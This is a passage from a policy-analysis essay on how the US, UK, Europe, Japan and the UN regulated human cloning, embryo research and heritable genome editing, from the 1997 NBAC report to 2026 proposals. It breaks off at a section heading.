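On 24 February President Clinton gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission ninety days to review the legal and ethical issues of cloning. A week later he barred the use of federal money for cloning people. Harold Shapiro, the president of Princeton University, chaired the commission, and its members included James Childress, Alta Charo and Alexander Capron. The commission sought papers and presentations from scientists, from Jewish, Catholic, Protestant and Muslim scholars, and from Leon Kass and Ruth Macklin. It delivered *Cloning Human Beings* (1997) on 9 June, two weeks late.

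The commissioners agreed that it was morally unacceptable "at this time" for anyone to try to make a child by nuclear transfer, because the fetus and child would face unacceptable risks. Shapiro told Clinton that the commissioners could not agree on all the other ethical issues. They asked Congress to ban such attempts in both private and federally funded clinics, but wanted the ban to expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it.

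The commissioners explained their reliance on safety in a chapter called *Legal and Policy Considerations*. American courts give special protection to decisions about having children. If a court decided that cloning was a way of having them, the government would need a compelling reason to forbid it, and speculation about a child's psychology or family life might not be enough. The physical danger would justify a ban even under that standard. The commissioners also thought that theology could not be the sole basis of policy in a religiously diverse country that separates church and state, a position close to Rawls's. They thought the other objections together made a strong political case against cloning, but considered them partly speculative and partly dependent on values that not all Americans share.

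The expiry date followed from this reasoning, since a ban that rests on danger should end when the danger does. The commissioners also argued that few people would ever want to clone themselves or a relative, so nobody would lobby hard to repeal an outdated ban, and a couple with a compelling reason might have no way around it.

Pat Mooney, whose campaign group later became the ETC Group, complained that the commissioners had "sidestepped all the tough ethical issues". Baptist Press pointed out that private clinics could go on cloning human embryos as long as nobody implanted them. The commissioners had deliberately excluded embryo research on the grounds that the 1994 NIH panel, the administration and Congress had recently dealt with it.

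Mooney's complaint fits the recommendations better than the rest of the report, which has chapters on religion and ethics. Still, the outcome is close to what Evans would have predicted. The commissioners disagreed about ends and had a deadline, so they based their advice on safety, the one reason they all accepted. The proposed ban matched that reason closely. It covered only nuclear transfer, although the commissioners noted that any other way of making a genetic copy of a person would raise most of the same non-safety concerns.

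Clinton accepted the advice and proposed a bill the same day, in his *Remarks Announcing Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation* (1997). A draft of the bill in the files of the White House Domestic Policy Council would have required the commission to report again, within four and a half years, on whether to continue the ban. Congress never passed the bill.

### What the President's Council thought was at stake

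Five years later Kass was chairing the President's Council on Bioethics, and cloning was its first subject. *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), the Council's report, began with what it means to have a child before considering how cloning might affect that. In a passage reproduced on Contemporary Thinkers, a website on political thought, the members wrote that they had avoided "a thin utilitarian calculus of costs and benefits".

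One of their arguments was about identity. If a couple cloned a son who died at ten, they would already know what he had looked like and what he had been good at, and the new boy would grow up being constantly compared with him. Identical twins share their genes but don't have this problem, because neither lived before the other. But the harm depends on what the parents expect, and many ordinary children also grow up being compared with a brother or a famous father.

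The members also worried that parents might come to see cloned children as products made to order, because these children would be the first people whose entire genetic makeup someone had selected in advance. This is close to Habermas's distinction between the grown and the made. Critics of in vitro fertilisation had made a similar prediction, and parents do not seem to love children conceived this way any less. However, those parents had not chosen their children's entire genetic makeup.

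The argument about family was that cloning confuses the generations. A woman who carried her own clone would give birth to her twin, and the girl's grandparents would be her genetic parents. Adoption and sperm donation already separate genetic from social parenthood, and families manage, so the objection needs a further reason why this confusion would be worse. The members raised two other concerns, that cloning could be used for private eugenics and that it could change how society regards its children.

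They also turned the safety argument into a permanent objection. In animals, more than 90 per cent of attempts to start a cloned pregnancy had failed to produce a live birth, and many of the clones born alive were deformed or disabled. Testing whether cloning was safe in people would mean making the first cloned children, and the members thought that experiment would be unethical whenever it was done. A critic could say the same about the first baby from in vitro fertilisation, so the argument depends on the animal evidence and would weaken if cloned monkeys were routinely healthy.

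All the members opposed cloning to produce children, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning* (2006), they could not agree on which objection mattered most. Members of the National Commission in the 1970s had similarly agreed about cases but differed about reasons. People who disagree about ends can therefore still agree on a rule.

### Seventeen members and three positions on embryos

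The Council was divided over cloning for research. A scientist would make a cloned embryo from a patient's skin cell, grow it for several days and then destroy it to obtain embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any tissue. The patient's immune system should accept tissue grown from these cells.

Some members thought it wrong to create human life in order to use it up, however great the benefit. Others thought the early embryo had an intermediate status, so it deserved respect but could be used for important research in its first 14 days. A few thought it deserved no more protection than other human cells.

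Ten members recommended a four-year moratorium on such research, and seven wanted it to go ahead under regulation. Walen (2002), in *Cloning for Research and Therapy, Not to Produce Children*, reported that only seven of the ten wanted an eventual ban. According to the Congressional Research Service, nine members had supported the research without a moratorium at a meeting in June. Two of them then changed their votes, saying they had no ethical objection to the research but wanted more time for discussion.

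Michael Sandel voted with the seven who wanted research to proceed, and Gilbert Meilaender voted with Kass for the moratorium. Both thought a commission should discuss the meaning of parenthood, and both feared a world in which people design their children. Their agreement on these points did not settle what is owed to an embryo in its first week.

### Why Congress passed no ban

The same division blocked legislation. Council members described opposition to cloned children as unanimous in Congress, but Congress never banned the practice.

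| Date | Chamber | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 1998 | Senate | A bill to ban all human cloning failed when a motion to end debate lost by 42 to 54 |
| July 2001 | House | Members passed a ban on all human cloning by 265 to 162 |
| June 2002 | Senate | Leaders could not agree on how to vote on two rival bills |
| February 2003 | House | Members passed a similar ban by 241 to 155, after rejecting one that covered only reproductive cloning and would have expired in ten years |
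| 2003–04 | Senate | The House bill stalled |

The House bills, sponsored by Representative Dave Weldon of Florida, would have banned cloning an embryo for any purpose and importing any product made from one. According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), supporters thought a narrower ban would be impossible to enforce, because once laboratories held cloned embryos, someone could quietly implant one. Council members who opposed the research found it repugnant that a narrower ban would let scientists create cloned embryos on condition that nobody allowed them to live. Opponents said the Weldon bills would delay medical research and keep Americans from getting treatments developed in other countries.

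Each side therefore preferred no law to the other side's law. The best evidence is in *Federal Policies on Cloning*, by the Center for Genetics and Society, which wanted reproductive cloning banned. All 42 senators who voted to end debate in 1998 were Republicans who opposed abortion. Biotechnology companies officially supported the rival Democratic bill, which banned only reproductive cloning, but made no effort to pass it once the Republican bill had failed. Supporters of abortion rights hesitated to criticise research cloning in case doing so raised the moral status of embryos. The matter also did not seem urgent. Senator Kennedy told the Senate that "no reputable scientist wants to clone human beings."

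By 2002 several people had announced that they would try to clone a human. The Senate was about evenly split, with a dozen members undecided, according to California Healthline's *Proposed Cloning Bans 'Appear Dead' in Senate, Passage Not Likely Anytime Soon*. BioWorld reported that Senator Sam Brownback of Kansas, who wanted a ban on cloning for research as well as for reproduction, refused the terms the Democrats offered for a debate. Brownback then tried to amend a terrorism bill to forbid patents on cloned humans, but that also failed. Less than two years later Congress quietly added a ban on patenting human organisms to a spending law, and in 2011 it made the ban permanent.

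The commission's safety-based ban also failed, so the deadlock does not show that arguments about ends are weaker than arguments about safety. It does count against the commission's hope that Congress could deal with cloned children and leave embryos for later. To people who thought an embryo was a human life, passing a law that only stopped cloned embryos from being born meant siding against them. Sandel had made the same point against Rawls about abortion.

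The Council's report probably changed few votes. The House had passed the first Weldon bill a year before the report appeared, and it passed the second by a smaller majority.

States could pass their own laws. By April 2006, thirteen states prohibited reproductive cloning. Six of these clearly prohibited research cloning too, while California and New Jersey expressly permitted it. At least three states also tried temporary bans like the one the 1997 commission had recommended. California replaced its five-year ban with a permanent one in 2002, Louisiana's expired in 2003, and Rhode Island's was due to expire in 2010. An expiry date can prompt a legislature to reconsider a ban, as the commissioners hoped, but it can also let the ban lapse without anyone deciding to end it.

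### Embryos and federal money

Opponents of embryo research had much more success with spending laws. In January 1996, Congress adopted the Dickey-Wicker amendment, a rider named after its sponsors, Representatives Jay Dickey and Roger Wicker. It forbids the health department to pay for creating human embryos for research, or for research that destroys them or exposes them to more risk than the rules allow for a fetus in the womb. Its definition of an embryo includes one made by cloning. Clinton had already refused in 1994 to fund the creation of embryos for research, but he had been willing to fund research on spare embryos from fertility clinics, and the rider ruled that out too.

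People objected to destroying embryos long before the rider, so the objection passes the first of the four tests. The text includes no reason, although its comparison with a fetus in the womb gives a good idea of the reasoning behind it. The rider's limits are hard to square with a strong version of the argument, because an embryo that deserves the protection due to a child deserves it in a privately funded laboratory too. They fit almost exactly with the weaker argument that citizens who regard this research as killing should not have to pay for it. Someone who thinks embryos have little moral status could still accept that argument.

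The rider was also easy to pass. Congress attached it to a bill that kept the government open after two shutdowns, and Clinton could not have vetoed the rider without vetoing the bill. That explains how it passed, but not why its sponsors wanted it or why Congress has kept it for thirty years. Evans's theory predicts that a rule about ends will not loosen as techniques improve, and this rule has hardly changed since before Dolly the sheep was born.

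Officials could still argue about what the funding ban covered. Scientists first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, with private money. The health department's lawyers then advised that stem cells are not embryos, so the government could fund work on them if someone else had destroyed the embryo. On 9 August 2001 President Bush accepted part of this reasoning. He allowed federal funding for stem cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory) that already existed, because "the life and death decision has already been made". He refused funding for lines derived later, so that the prospect of a grant would not encourage anyone to destroy an embryo.

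This rule fits its stated reason better than any other American rule on embryos, because the cut-off date makes sense only if destroying embryos is wrong. It was also easy to undo. In May 2005 the House voted 238 to 194 to fund research on newer lines. The Senate agreed in July 2006, by 63 to 37, but Bush vetoed the bill, his first veto as president. In March 2009 President Obama reversed the policy with an executive order. He could not lift the Dickey–Wicker rider, however, so federal funding for deriving the cells was still banned.

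The dispute has returned in a technical form. In January the NIH (2026) stopped reviewing new embryonic lines for its registry, which lists those that grant holders may use, while it assessed whether scientists still needed them. Researchers could keep using the 503 lines already approved. The agency gave practical reasons: applications had declined, its last approval was in December 2023, and other kinds of stem cell had improved. It did not argue that the research was wrong, but members of Congress who replied in April did. Their letter, from Grassley (2026) and others, called earlier policies "unethical" and asked the agency to close the registry. The Washington Examiner's *Anti-abortion Republicans call on NIH to stop human embryonic stem cell research* (2026) reported that Wicker, now a senator, was one of the organisers. The International Society for Stem Cell Research answered that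 embryonic cells were still essential and that the pause could disrupt clinical research, according to the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity. If the NIH closes the registry, its official reasons may reveal little about who persuaded it.

### How Britain settled on 14 days

Britain had to consider how to regulate embryo research before anyone cloned a sheep. The first baby from in vitro fertilisation was born there in 1978, and in 1982 the government appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. When its members reported in 1984, they thought that the question "When does a person begin?" mixed fact with moral judgment, so they asked instead how it was right to treat an embryo. They proposed letting scientists study embryos for up to 14 days under licence from a new authority, and making research after that, or without a licence, a crime.

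The limit had a basis in biology. At about 15 days the primitive streak appears, a line of cells that marks where the body will form. Until then an embryo can still split into twins, so it is hard to call it one individual already. But the committee could have picked another stage. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes Warnock's practical reason for choosing a number of days: "everyone can count up to 14".

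The 14-day limit did not end the disagreement. Three of the committee's sixteen members opposed all research on embryos, and four others opposed creating embryos for it. In 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to stop embryo research, but its opponents delayed it until it ran out of time. Scientists and patients' groups then campaigned for five years. In 1990 the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow the research, and Parliament made the 14-day limit law and set up the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA).

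Warnock's argument does well on the tests. It preceded the Act, which contains both the limit and the licensing body she proposed. The Act also binds every laboratory, whoever funds it, so it fits a claim about what an embryo is owed much better than the American rider does. The campaign is a serious rival explanation for the vote in favour of research, but the campaigners were defending terms that the committee had written. In 1979, before Warnock's proposal, the US Ethics Advisory Board had also recommended a 14-day limit, but only as a condition of federal funding, and officials let the board lapse.

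Britain used this law to regulate cloning. In January 2001 Parliament widened the purposes for which the HFEA could license embryo research, and ministers promised a separate ban on reproductive cloning. That November a court ruled that the 1990 Act did not cover cloned embryos, because it defined an embryo by fertilisation. Within three weeks Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001, which made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation. Higher courts later overturned the ruling. In 2004 the HFEA licensed scientists in Newcastle to clone embryos for research.

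The order in which a country takes up questions about cloning and embryo research can affect its laws as much as the arguments do. British opponents of embryo research could not delay a ban on reproductive cloning as their American counterparts had, because the government controlled the parliamentary timetable and Parliament had already voted on embryo research.

### Where the limit stands in 2026

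For decades the 14-day limit had no practical effect, because scientists could not keep embryos alive that long. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York grew them for 12 or 13 days. The International Society for Stem Cell Research later relaxed its own 14-day recommendation, as the Progress Educational Trust notes, and the HFEA has asked the government to extend the limit in law.

On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, recommended raising the limit on embryo research from 14 days to a maximum of 30. Scientists could then study how the neural tube closes to form the beginnings of the brain and spinal cord, and how the first organs develop. Each research team would have to justify its own time limit, and the HFEA would enforce it as a condition of the licence. The Council argued that the research might improve fertility treatment and reduce miscarriage,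 and it held a public dialogue before making its recommendation. The legal limit remains 14 days until Parliament changes it.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, the philosopher Anna Smajdor questioned whether the rule had ever been a moral constraint, since scientists began asking for an extension only when they could reach its limit. She added that the people promising benefits had the most to gain, and that earlier promises about stem cells now seemed exaggerated. Robin Lovell-Badge, a developmental biologist, welcomed the proposal because so little is known about this period of development.

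Smajdor is right about the timing, but the timing also fits another explanation. If members of the committee were weighing respect for embryos against medical benefit, it would be reasonable to reconsider the limit once research after day 14 could produce some benefit. Smajdor's explanation is right if the limit moves whenever scientists approach it. But if the limit is a real moral compromise, its defenders should be able to name a stage of development that no benefit would justify passing.

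### Treaties and a declaration

European governments quickly agreed on a treaty based on an argument about ends. In January 1998, less than a year after the announcement of Dolly, the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, opened for signature a protocol that prohibits creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. The reason given in its preamble is that such cloning uses human beings as instruments, contrary to their dignity. The ban has no expiry date and covers every technique. It came into force in 2001, and more than twenty countries have ratified it, though Britain has not. The drafters avoided the American deadlock by letting each country define "human being", which left the treatment of cloned embryos to national law.

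Governments at the United Nations had the same argument as Congress. France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that it also ban cloning for research, and in 2003 a committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the decision. The General Assembly gave up on a treaty and in March 2005 adopted a declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on countries to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Governments could read that phrase as condemning research cloning or as leaving the question open. Britain voted against the declaration and continued to license research cloning.

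| Rule | What it restricts | Whom it binds | Reason in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dickey–Wicker rider (1996) | Creating or destroying embryos for research | Users of US health department money | None |
| UK Act of 1990 | Research without a licence or after 14 days | Everyone in the UK | None |
| Council of Europe protocol (1998) | Making genetically identical human beings | Countries that ratify it | Human dignity |
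| UK Act of 2001 | Implanting an embryo not made by fertilisation | Everyone in the UK | None |
| UN declaration (2005) | Human cloning incompatible with dignity | Nobody | Human dignity |

The two texts that appeal to dignity stopped no research under way at the time, and the rules that did restrict working laboratories give no reason. The second test, whether a rule gives the argument as its reason, may therefore be too strict for subjects like this one. Legislators who disagree about why an embryo matters can still vote for the same limit if they don't have to endorse a reason for it.

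### Why there are no cloned children

No birth of a cloned child has been confirmed, even in places that never banned human cloning. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect that believes extraterrestrials created life on Earth, announced the birth of a cloned girl, but it never produced a genetic test. Two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panos Zavos, claimed to have started cloned pregnancies, but no baby is known to have resulted.

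Human cells were hard to clone. In 2001 the American company Advanced Cell Technology put new nuclei into 19 human eggs. Seven began to divide, and none got past six cells. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk announced stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2004 and 2005, but his university found that he had fabricated the results. He had also used eggs from junior scientists in his laboratory. Researchers in Oregon finally obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013. They did the embryo research without federal money. The Dickey–Wicker rider had made their work harder to pay for but had not prevented it.

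By then most scientists had lost interest. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and a colleague in Kyoto showed that adding four genes to a mouse's skin cells made them behave like embryonic stem cells, and the next year two teams did the same with human cells. These induced pluripotent stem cells can match a patient without using eggs or destroying embryos. In 2007 Wilmut, who had a British licence to clone human embryos, announced that he would use Yamanaka's method instead. Since the law allowed him to continue, his decision is good evidence that a better technique, rather than a prohibition, ended most research cloning. Moral objections may have contributed indirectly, because the controversy gave scientists another reason to look for a method that avoided embryos.

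Reproductive cloning has no such substitute, since there is no other way to get a genetic copy of someone. It has become only slightly less dangerous. In 2018 scientists in Shanghai reported two healthy cloned monkeys from 79 embryos made with fetal cells. When they used cells from adult monkeys, the kind needed to clone an adult, 181 embryos led to two births, and both infants soon died. With results like these, no reputable clinic would have offered cloning even if every government had allowed it.

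The law would matter more if cloning became about as safe as in vitro fertilisation. A British clinic that cloned a human being would still be committing a crime. In an American state with no ban, the main obstacle would be the Food and Drug Administration, which told researchers in 2001 that they needed its permission to clone a human being. Some lawyers doubt that it has this power. The Center for Genetics and Society points out that even if it does, the agency can consider only whether a procedure is safe and effective.

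## Enhancement and inherited genome editing: which reason holds the line?

Many couples want to spare their children a disease that runs in the family, and some would pay for a taller or cleverer child, whereas hardly anyone has wanted to clone a child. Embryo editing might one day offer both health and enhancement. The United States, Britain and China all prevent clinics from starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and Japan passed a law against it in July 2026. Supporters of these rules argue that editing is too dangerous, that it misuses embryos, that it will lead to enhancement, or that only rich families will benefit. Each argument would justify banning somewhat different things, so comparing the rules with related practices gives some idea of which argument matters most.

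### Where treatment ends

Enhancement means improving a trait beyond what is needed to treat or prevent disease, so the definition depends on what counts as a disease. In the 1970s the philosopher Christopher Boorse proposed that a disease is the failure of a body part to work as it normally does in people of the same age and sex. The philosopher Norman Daniels built a theory of fair health care on this idea. He thought a health system owes people normal functioning, because illness deprives them of opportunities, but doesn't generally owe them an advantage over others.

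Daniels compared two boys whom doctors expect to grow to about 160 centimetres. One has a brain tumour that stops him making growth hormone, and the other has short parents. Only the first has a disease, but both will meet the same prejudice for being short. In 2003 the FDA approved growth hormone for very short children with no hormone deficiency, roughly the shortest 1 per cent. Federal law already made it a crime to distribute the hormone except for a disease or other recognised medical condition. So at least one American law rests on the distinction between treatment and enhancement, although officials can move the line by recognising a new condition.

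Prevention is even harder to classify. Some people inherit a gene variant that keeps their cholesterol very low, and they have fewer heart attacks. Editing an embryo to carry it would prevent disease, but it would also give a healthy child an advantage that most people lack.

### Better children and best children

Leon Kass's Council examined enhancement in *Beyond Therapy* (2003). The members found the distinction between therapy and enhancement a useful starting point but too weak to settle the ethical questions, partly because it depends on a disputed idea of what is normal. They organised the report around what people want from biotechnology: better children, superior performance, ageless bodies and happy souls. They worried, for example, that a child who behaves well because of a stimulant may learn to credit the drug instead of making an effort. They doubted that parents would soon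 be able to design babies by genetic engineering.

Gilbert Meilaender said the Council's members could debate ends at length. Their report on enhancement, however, proposed no legislation, and no rule is known to have followed from it. In 2004 the Council asked Congress for several limits on reproductive technology, but none on choosing embryos for their traits.

Julian Savulescu had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2001. His principle of procreative beneficence holds that parents should select, of the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. Savulescu thought that a couple with two embryos, differing only in that one was predisposed to asthma, plainly had a reason to choose the other. He argued that asthma matters because it makes a life go worse. A poor memory can do that too, so he saw no reason to limit selection to avoiding disease. He presented the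 principle as a moral reason that other reasons could outweigh, and he opposed forcing parents to follow it.

Critics doubt that anyone can rank lives in this way. The philosopher Robert Sparrow pointed out that women live longer than men, so the principle seems to imply that parents should have girls. Prejudice causes a worse problem, because in a racist society a child with lighter skin might expect an easier life, and parents who chose one would be giving in to the racism. Savulescu could answer that it is better to change the society, but a couple at a clinic can't do that before choosing an embryo.

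No legislature is known to have adopted the principle. The closest match is a British law of 2008, which bars clinics from preferring an embryo with a known serious abnormality to one without. But the law also allows clinics to test embryos only for serious medical conditions and a few related purposes, so it forbids most of the selection that Savulescu defended.

### What happened to "broad societal consensus"

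In April 2015, scientists in Guangzhou, China, reported that they had used CRISPR on human embryos that could not have developed into babies. That December, scientists and ethicists met in Washington for the first international summit on human gene editing. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos in the clinic until researchers had dealt with safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application" (quoted in *Take No for an Answer on Genetic Engineering*, The New Atlantis).

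The second condition gave the public a say in whether to proceed at all, which Sheila Jasanoff and others had accused scientists of denying it. But the organisers did not explain who would measure consensus or how much agreement would be enough.

In February 2017 a National Academies committee dropped the condition of consensus, asking instead for continuing public participation, and concluded that clinical trials of inherited editing could be permissible under strict criteria. Couples would need to have no reasonable alternative. Doctors could edit only genes that cause or strongly predispose people to a serious disease, and could change them only to versions that are common in the population and associated with ordinary health. Researchers would need good evidence on risks and benefits, and plans to follow families for generations. Most of these criteria concern safety or procedure, but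 the restriction to serious disease limits what editing may be used for. The committee also wanted regulators to be able to stop the practice from spreading to other uses.

He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the first gene-edited babies in November 2018, just before the second summit, in Hong Kong. He had edited embryos to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of HIV need to infect cells. The father had HIV and the mother did not, but clinics could already prevent infection in such cases by washing the sperm. The editing therefore exposed the twin girls to risks for a benefit they hardly needed. The edits also failed to reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and his team had forged an ethics approval. A third edited child was born later.

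In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. China then amended its criminal code, and BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* reports that the code now prohibits implanting edited or cloned human embryos in people or animals. The amendment was a response to a scandal, much like the American law on human experiments after Tuskegee. Chinese guidelines had already prohibited what He did, but they did not provide for a prison sentence.

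The organisers of the Hong Kong summit strongly condemned the experiment, but also wrote that it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials. At the third summit, in London in 2023, they noted that "societal discussion and policy debate" had not "been concluded". A discussion can conclude without agreement, so this is a weaker requirement than the one in the 2015 statement. The original wording still appears in a Chinese government guideline, which makes "broad social consensus" one of the conditions for even considering clinical research, according to *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as 'irresponsible'*.

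The editors of The New Atlantis argue that the public had already reached a consensus against editing. They point to the many countries that prohibit it, and accuse the summits of holding an endless discussion that could only lead to looser rules. Opinion was more mixed in a 2020 Pew Research Center survey of 20 countries. Most people in every country approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease, but only about 14 per cent in the typical country approved of doing so to make a baby more intelligent. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* adds that in 16 of the countries most people also called gene-editing research a misuse of technology. These answers are hard to reconcile, but they suggest that the public cares more about the difference between treatment and enhancement than some philosophers do.

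### How the American rider works

The United States has no statute that makes inherited editing a crime. In June 2015, two months after the news from Guangzhou, a House spending bill proposed to stop the FDA from reviewing it. Reardon (2015) reports in *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing* that the bill would also have required a committee that included religious experts to examine a forthcoming report on embryos with DNA from three people. The restriction on the FDA became law in December as an appropriations rider, and Congress has renewed it every year since.

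Researchers must apply to the FDA before testing a new treatment on people, and they can normally begin 30 days after it receives the application unless it objects. The rider bars the agency from acknowledging any application for a trial that uses a human embryo "intentionally created or modified" to carry a heritable genetic change. The law then treats the application as never received, so the 30-day period never begins. Private laboratories can still edit embryos as long as nobody tries to start a pregnancy.

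In May 2019 a House subcommittee left the rider out of its draft bill. Fertility industry lobbyists had wanted it removed so that the FDA could consider mitochondrial donation, which lets some women avoid passing on a serious disease. The full Appropriations Committee put the rider back on 4 June. Scientific American's *Congress Revives Ban on Altering the DNA of Human Embryos* reported the members' reasons. Robert Aderholt, the Alabama Republican who had introduced the rider in 2015, mentioned He's experiment and said there were "too many unknowns, too many unintended consequences". Nita Lowey, the Democratic chair, supported the rider reluctantly and spoke of a moral obligation to advance science so that fewer parents would watch a child die. Sanford Bishop, who chaired the subcommittee, wanted Congress to discuss mitochondrial donation, but not during a vote on spending.

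Debbie Wasserman Schultz of Florida voted against the rider. She carries a BRCA2 variant that raises the risk of cancer, and hoped her family might one day stop passing it on.

None of these members is quoted appealing to the moral status of the embryo. The two Democrats who accepted the rider seem to have done so mainly because they thought the decision deserved a proper debate, which Congress has still not held. This weakens the claim that American democracy has settled the matter. Critics of scientific self-government might still welcome the delay. Benjamin Hurlbut, who co-wrote *CRISPR Democracy*, told Undark that the rider had "held a line" while people discussed whether to make the halt permanent.

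### Bans in other countries

Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, surveyed 106 countries and found relevant policies in 96. Seventy prohibited inherited editing outright, according to Dalhousie University (2020), and another five prohibited it with exceptions. None expressly permitted it. Two of the four researchers worked for the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against inherited editing, but the paper lists its classifications by country so that others can check them. The count includes guidelines and treaties as well as statutes, so not all seventy prohibitions are criminal laws.

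The strongest international rule is the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997, which binds 29 countries. It allows changes to the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if the aim is not to alter the genes of descendants. A 2022 re-examination left this rule unchanged, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Drawing a line* (2022). The official commentary on the convention refers to the fear that people would produce individuals or whole groups with chosen characteristics, so opposition to enhancement was part of the reason for the rule.

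People disagree about how typical that is. *The Wrong Way to Make Policy About Heritable Genome Modification*, written by opponents of inherited editing, says that legislators in the 1990s and early 2000s were responding to dangers to society. A Guardian editorial of July 2026, summarised by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), said that most of the bans are based on safety.

Japan's new law is a useful test case because its reasons are recent and explicit. *Japan Eyes Ban on Gene-Edited Babies* (Jiji Press, 2025) reports that a government panel called for discussion of legislation in 2019, after gene-edited babies were born in China. Japanese guidelines already forbade researchers to implant edited embryos, but JST (2025), the country's science agency, notes that they carried no penalties. Under the law, which takes effect on 24 July 2027, anyone who implants an edited embryo faces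 up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen, or both.

The public argument was largely about enhancement. The Star's *Genome-editing of babies to be banned in Japan under govt-proposed Bill* (2026) mentioned fears that parents would choose physical traits or intelligence, as well as safety. When the bill passed, Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"* described its purpose as preventing the creation of children to suit their parents' preferences. But Article 1 of the law, which Japan's health ministry (2026) circulated with its official notice, gives a different reason: editing could cause unpredictable genetic changes that seriously harm a person's development, and could affect individuals and society for generations. The law's stated aim is to protect human life and bodily safety and to support the sound development of science.

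Japan's genome editing law does not list human dignity among the things it protects, although the country's cloning law of 2000 does. Legislators knew the earlier law and referred to it in a definition. They may have thought that safety was easier to defend, or that including dignity would make it harder to permit medical uses later. The government must review the editing law within five years of its taking effect, in light of changes in the technology.

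An argument about public control had less success. The Communist Party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata (2026), reported that Shirakawa, one of the party's legislators, called in committee for the people directly concerned to take part. Under the law, three ministers write the research guidelines after hearing from a government science council, but they do not have to consult patients or disabled people.

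### Companies that want to edit embryos

In May 2025 the Global Observatory for Genome Editing, the body that Saha and others had proposed, held its own international summit. Its sessions on inherited editing focused on eugenics and social effects, according to Biopolitical Times' *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*. That month three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year global ban. They argued that inherited editing was unsafe and met little medical need, and they feared that enhancement for a privileged few could create a new branch of human evolution. Their members develop somatic therapies, so they have a commercial reason to avoid a scandal over edited babies, but that doesn't make their estimate of the risks wrong.

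Several new companies took the opposite view. Preventive, whose investors include Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, says it wants to find out whether editing can safely correct devastating genetic conditions. Bootstrap Bio has advertised a future in which tall and clever people are not the only ones with genes for those traits. Cathy Tie's company Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and she started another, Origin Genomics. In September, Origin was trying to show that the benefits of editing disease genes outweigh the risks, according to Stein's *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (2026).

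The medical market is small. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have several embryos tested and implant a healthy one. Editing is the only way to have a healthy child genetically related to both parents when every embryo would inherit the disease, as happens if both parents have sickle cell disease. A study of 19 single-gene disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that such couples have fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. A 2020 report by the American academies and Britain's Royal Society put the number of such couples at up to 200 in India for beta thalassaemia, and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa for sickle cell disease. The families with the greatest need therefore mostly live far from the companies' likely customers.

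At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry, a co-founder of the company Nucleostream, showed a slide that read "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement". Many opponents of editing would agree with that claim, though they would disagree with him about most other things. Paula Amato, a fertility doctor who advises Preventive, thinks editing could have wider medical use. An older woman with only two or three embryos, for example, might want to repair one instead of going through more rounds of IVF. But editing usually has to happen before anyone can test the embryo, so doctors would have to edit healthy embryos along with affected ones. The President's Commission raised this difficulty in 1982.

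The technique has improved since then, but it is still unreliable. Ordinary CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA, and the cell sometimes repairs the cut badly or loses a whole chromosome. Base editing changes a single DNA letter without cutting both strands. In June 2026 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University reported using it on human embryos. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, describes the work as editing at the single-cell stage. Chemical & Engineering News reported in a headline that the method fixed some mutations and created others.

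Another problem is mosaicism, in which some of an embryo's cells carry the edit and others don't. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and these may not match the rest, so an embryo could pass the test and still grow into a sick child.

Egli said that scientists should provide data and then let others take over the discussion. In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, the biologist Paul Knoepfler (2026) supported laboratory work of this kind but wanted a moratorium on using it to make babies. Unlike Egli, he thought scientists should be deeply involved in that debate.

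American law may not stop a company willing to go abroad. Reporters have linked Bootstrap Bio to Honduras and Preventive to the United Arab Emirates, while Origin Genomics says it will work only in the United States. Patents are another obstacle, because the Broad Institute, which licenses base editing, forbids its licensees to use it for human germline modification. This private rule could hinder a company even where no law prohibits its work.

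In December 2025 John Cornyn, a Republican senator from Texas, wrote to the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, about Preventive. He warned of "designer children", "evil and immoral eugenic practices", and parents destroying embryos that lack the traits they want (Senator Cornyn's office, 2025). He said some questions belong to "our Creator, not Silicon Valley elites". He asked Kennedy to make sure that companies were following the law, but did not propose a new one. Aderholt had defended the rider in 2019 by citing unknown risks, whereas Cornyn defended the same policy almost entirely on other grounds.

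### Three comparisons

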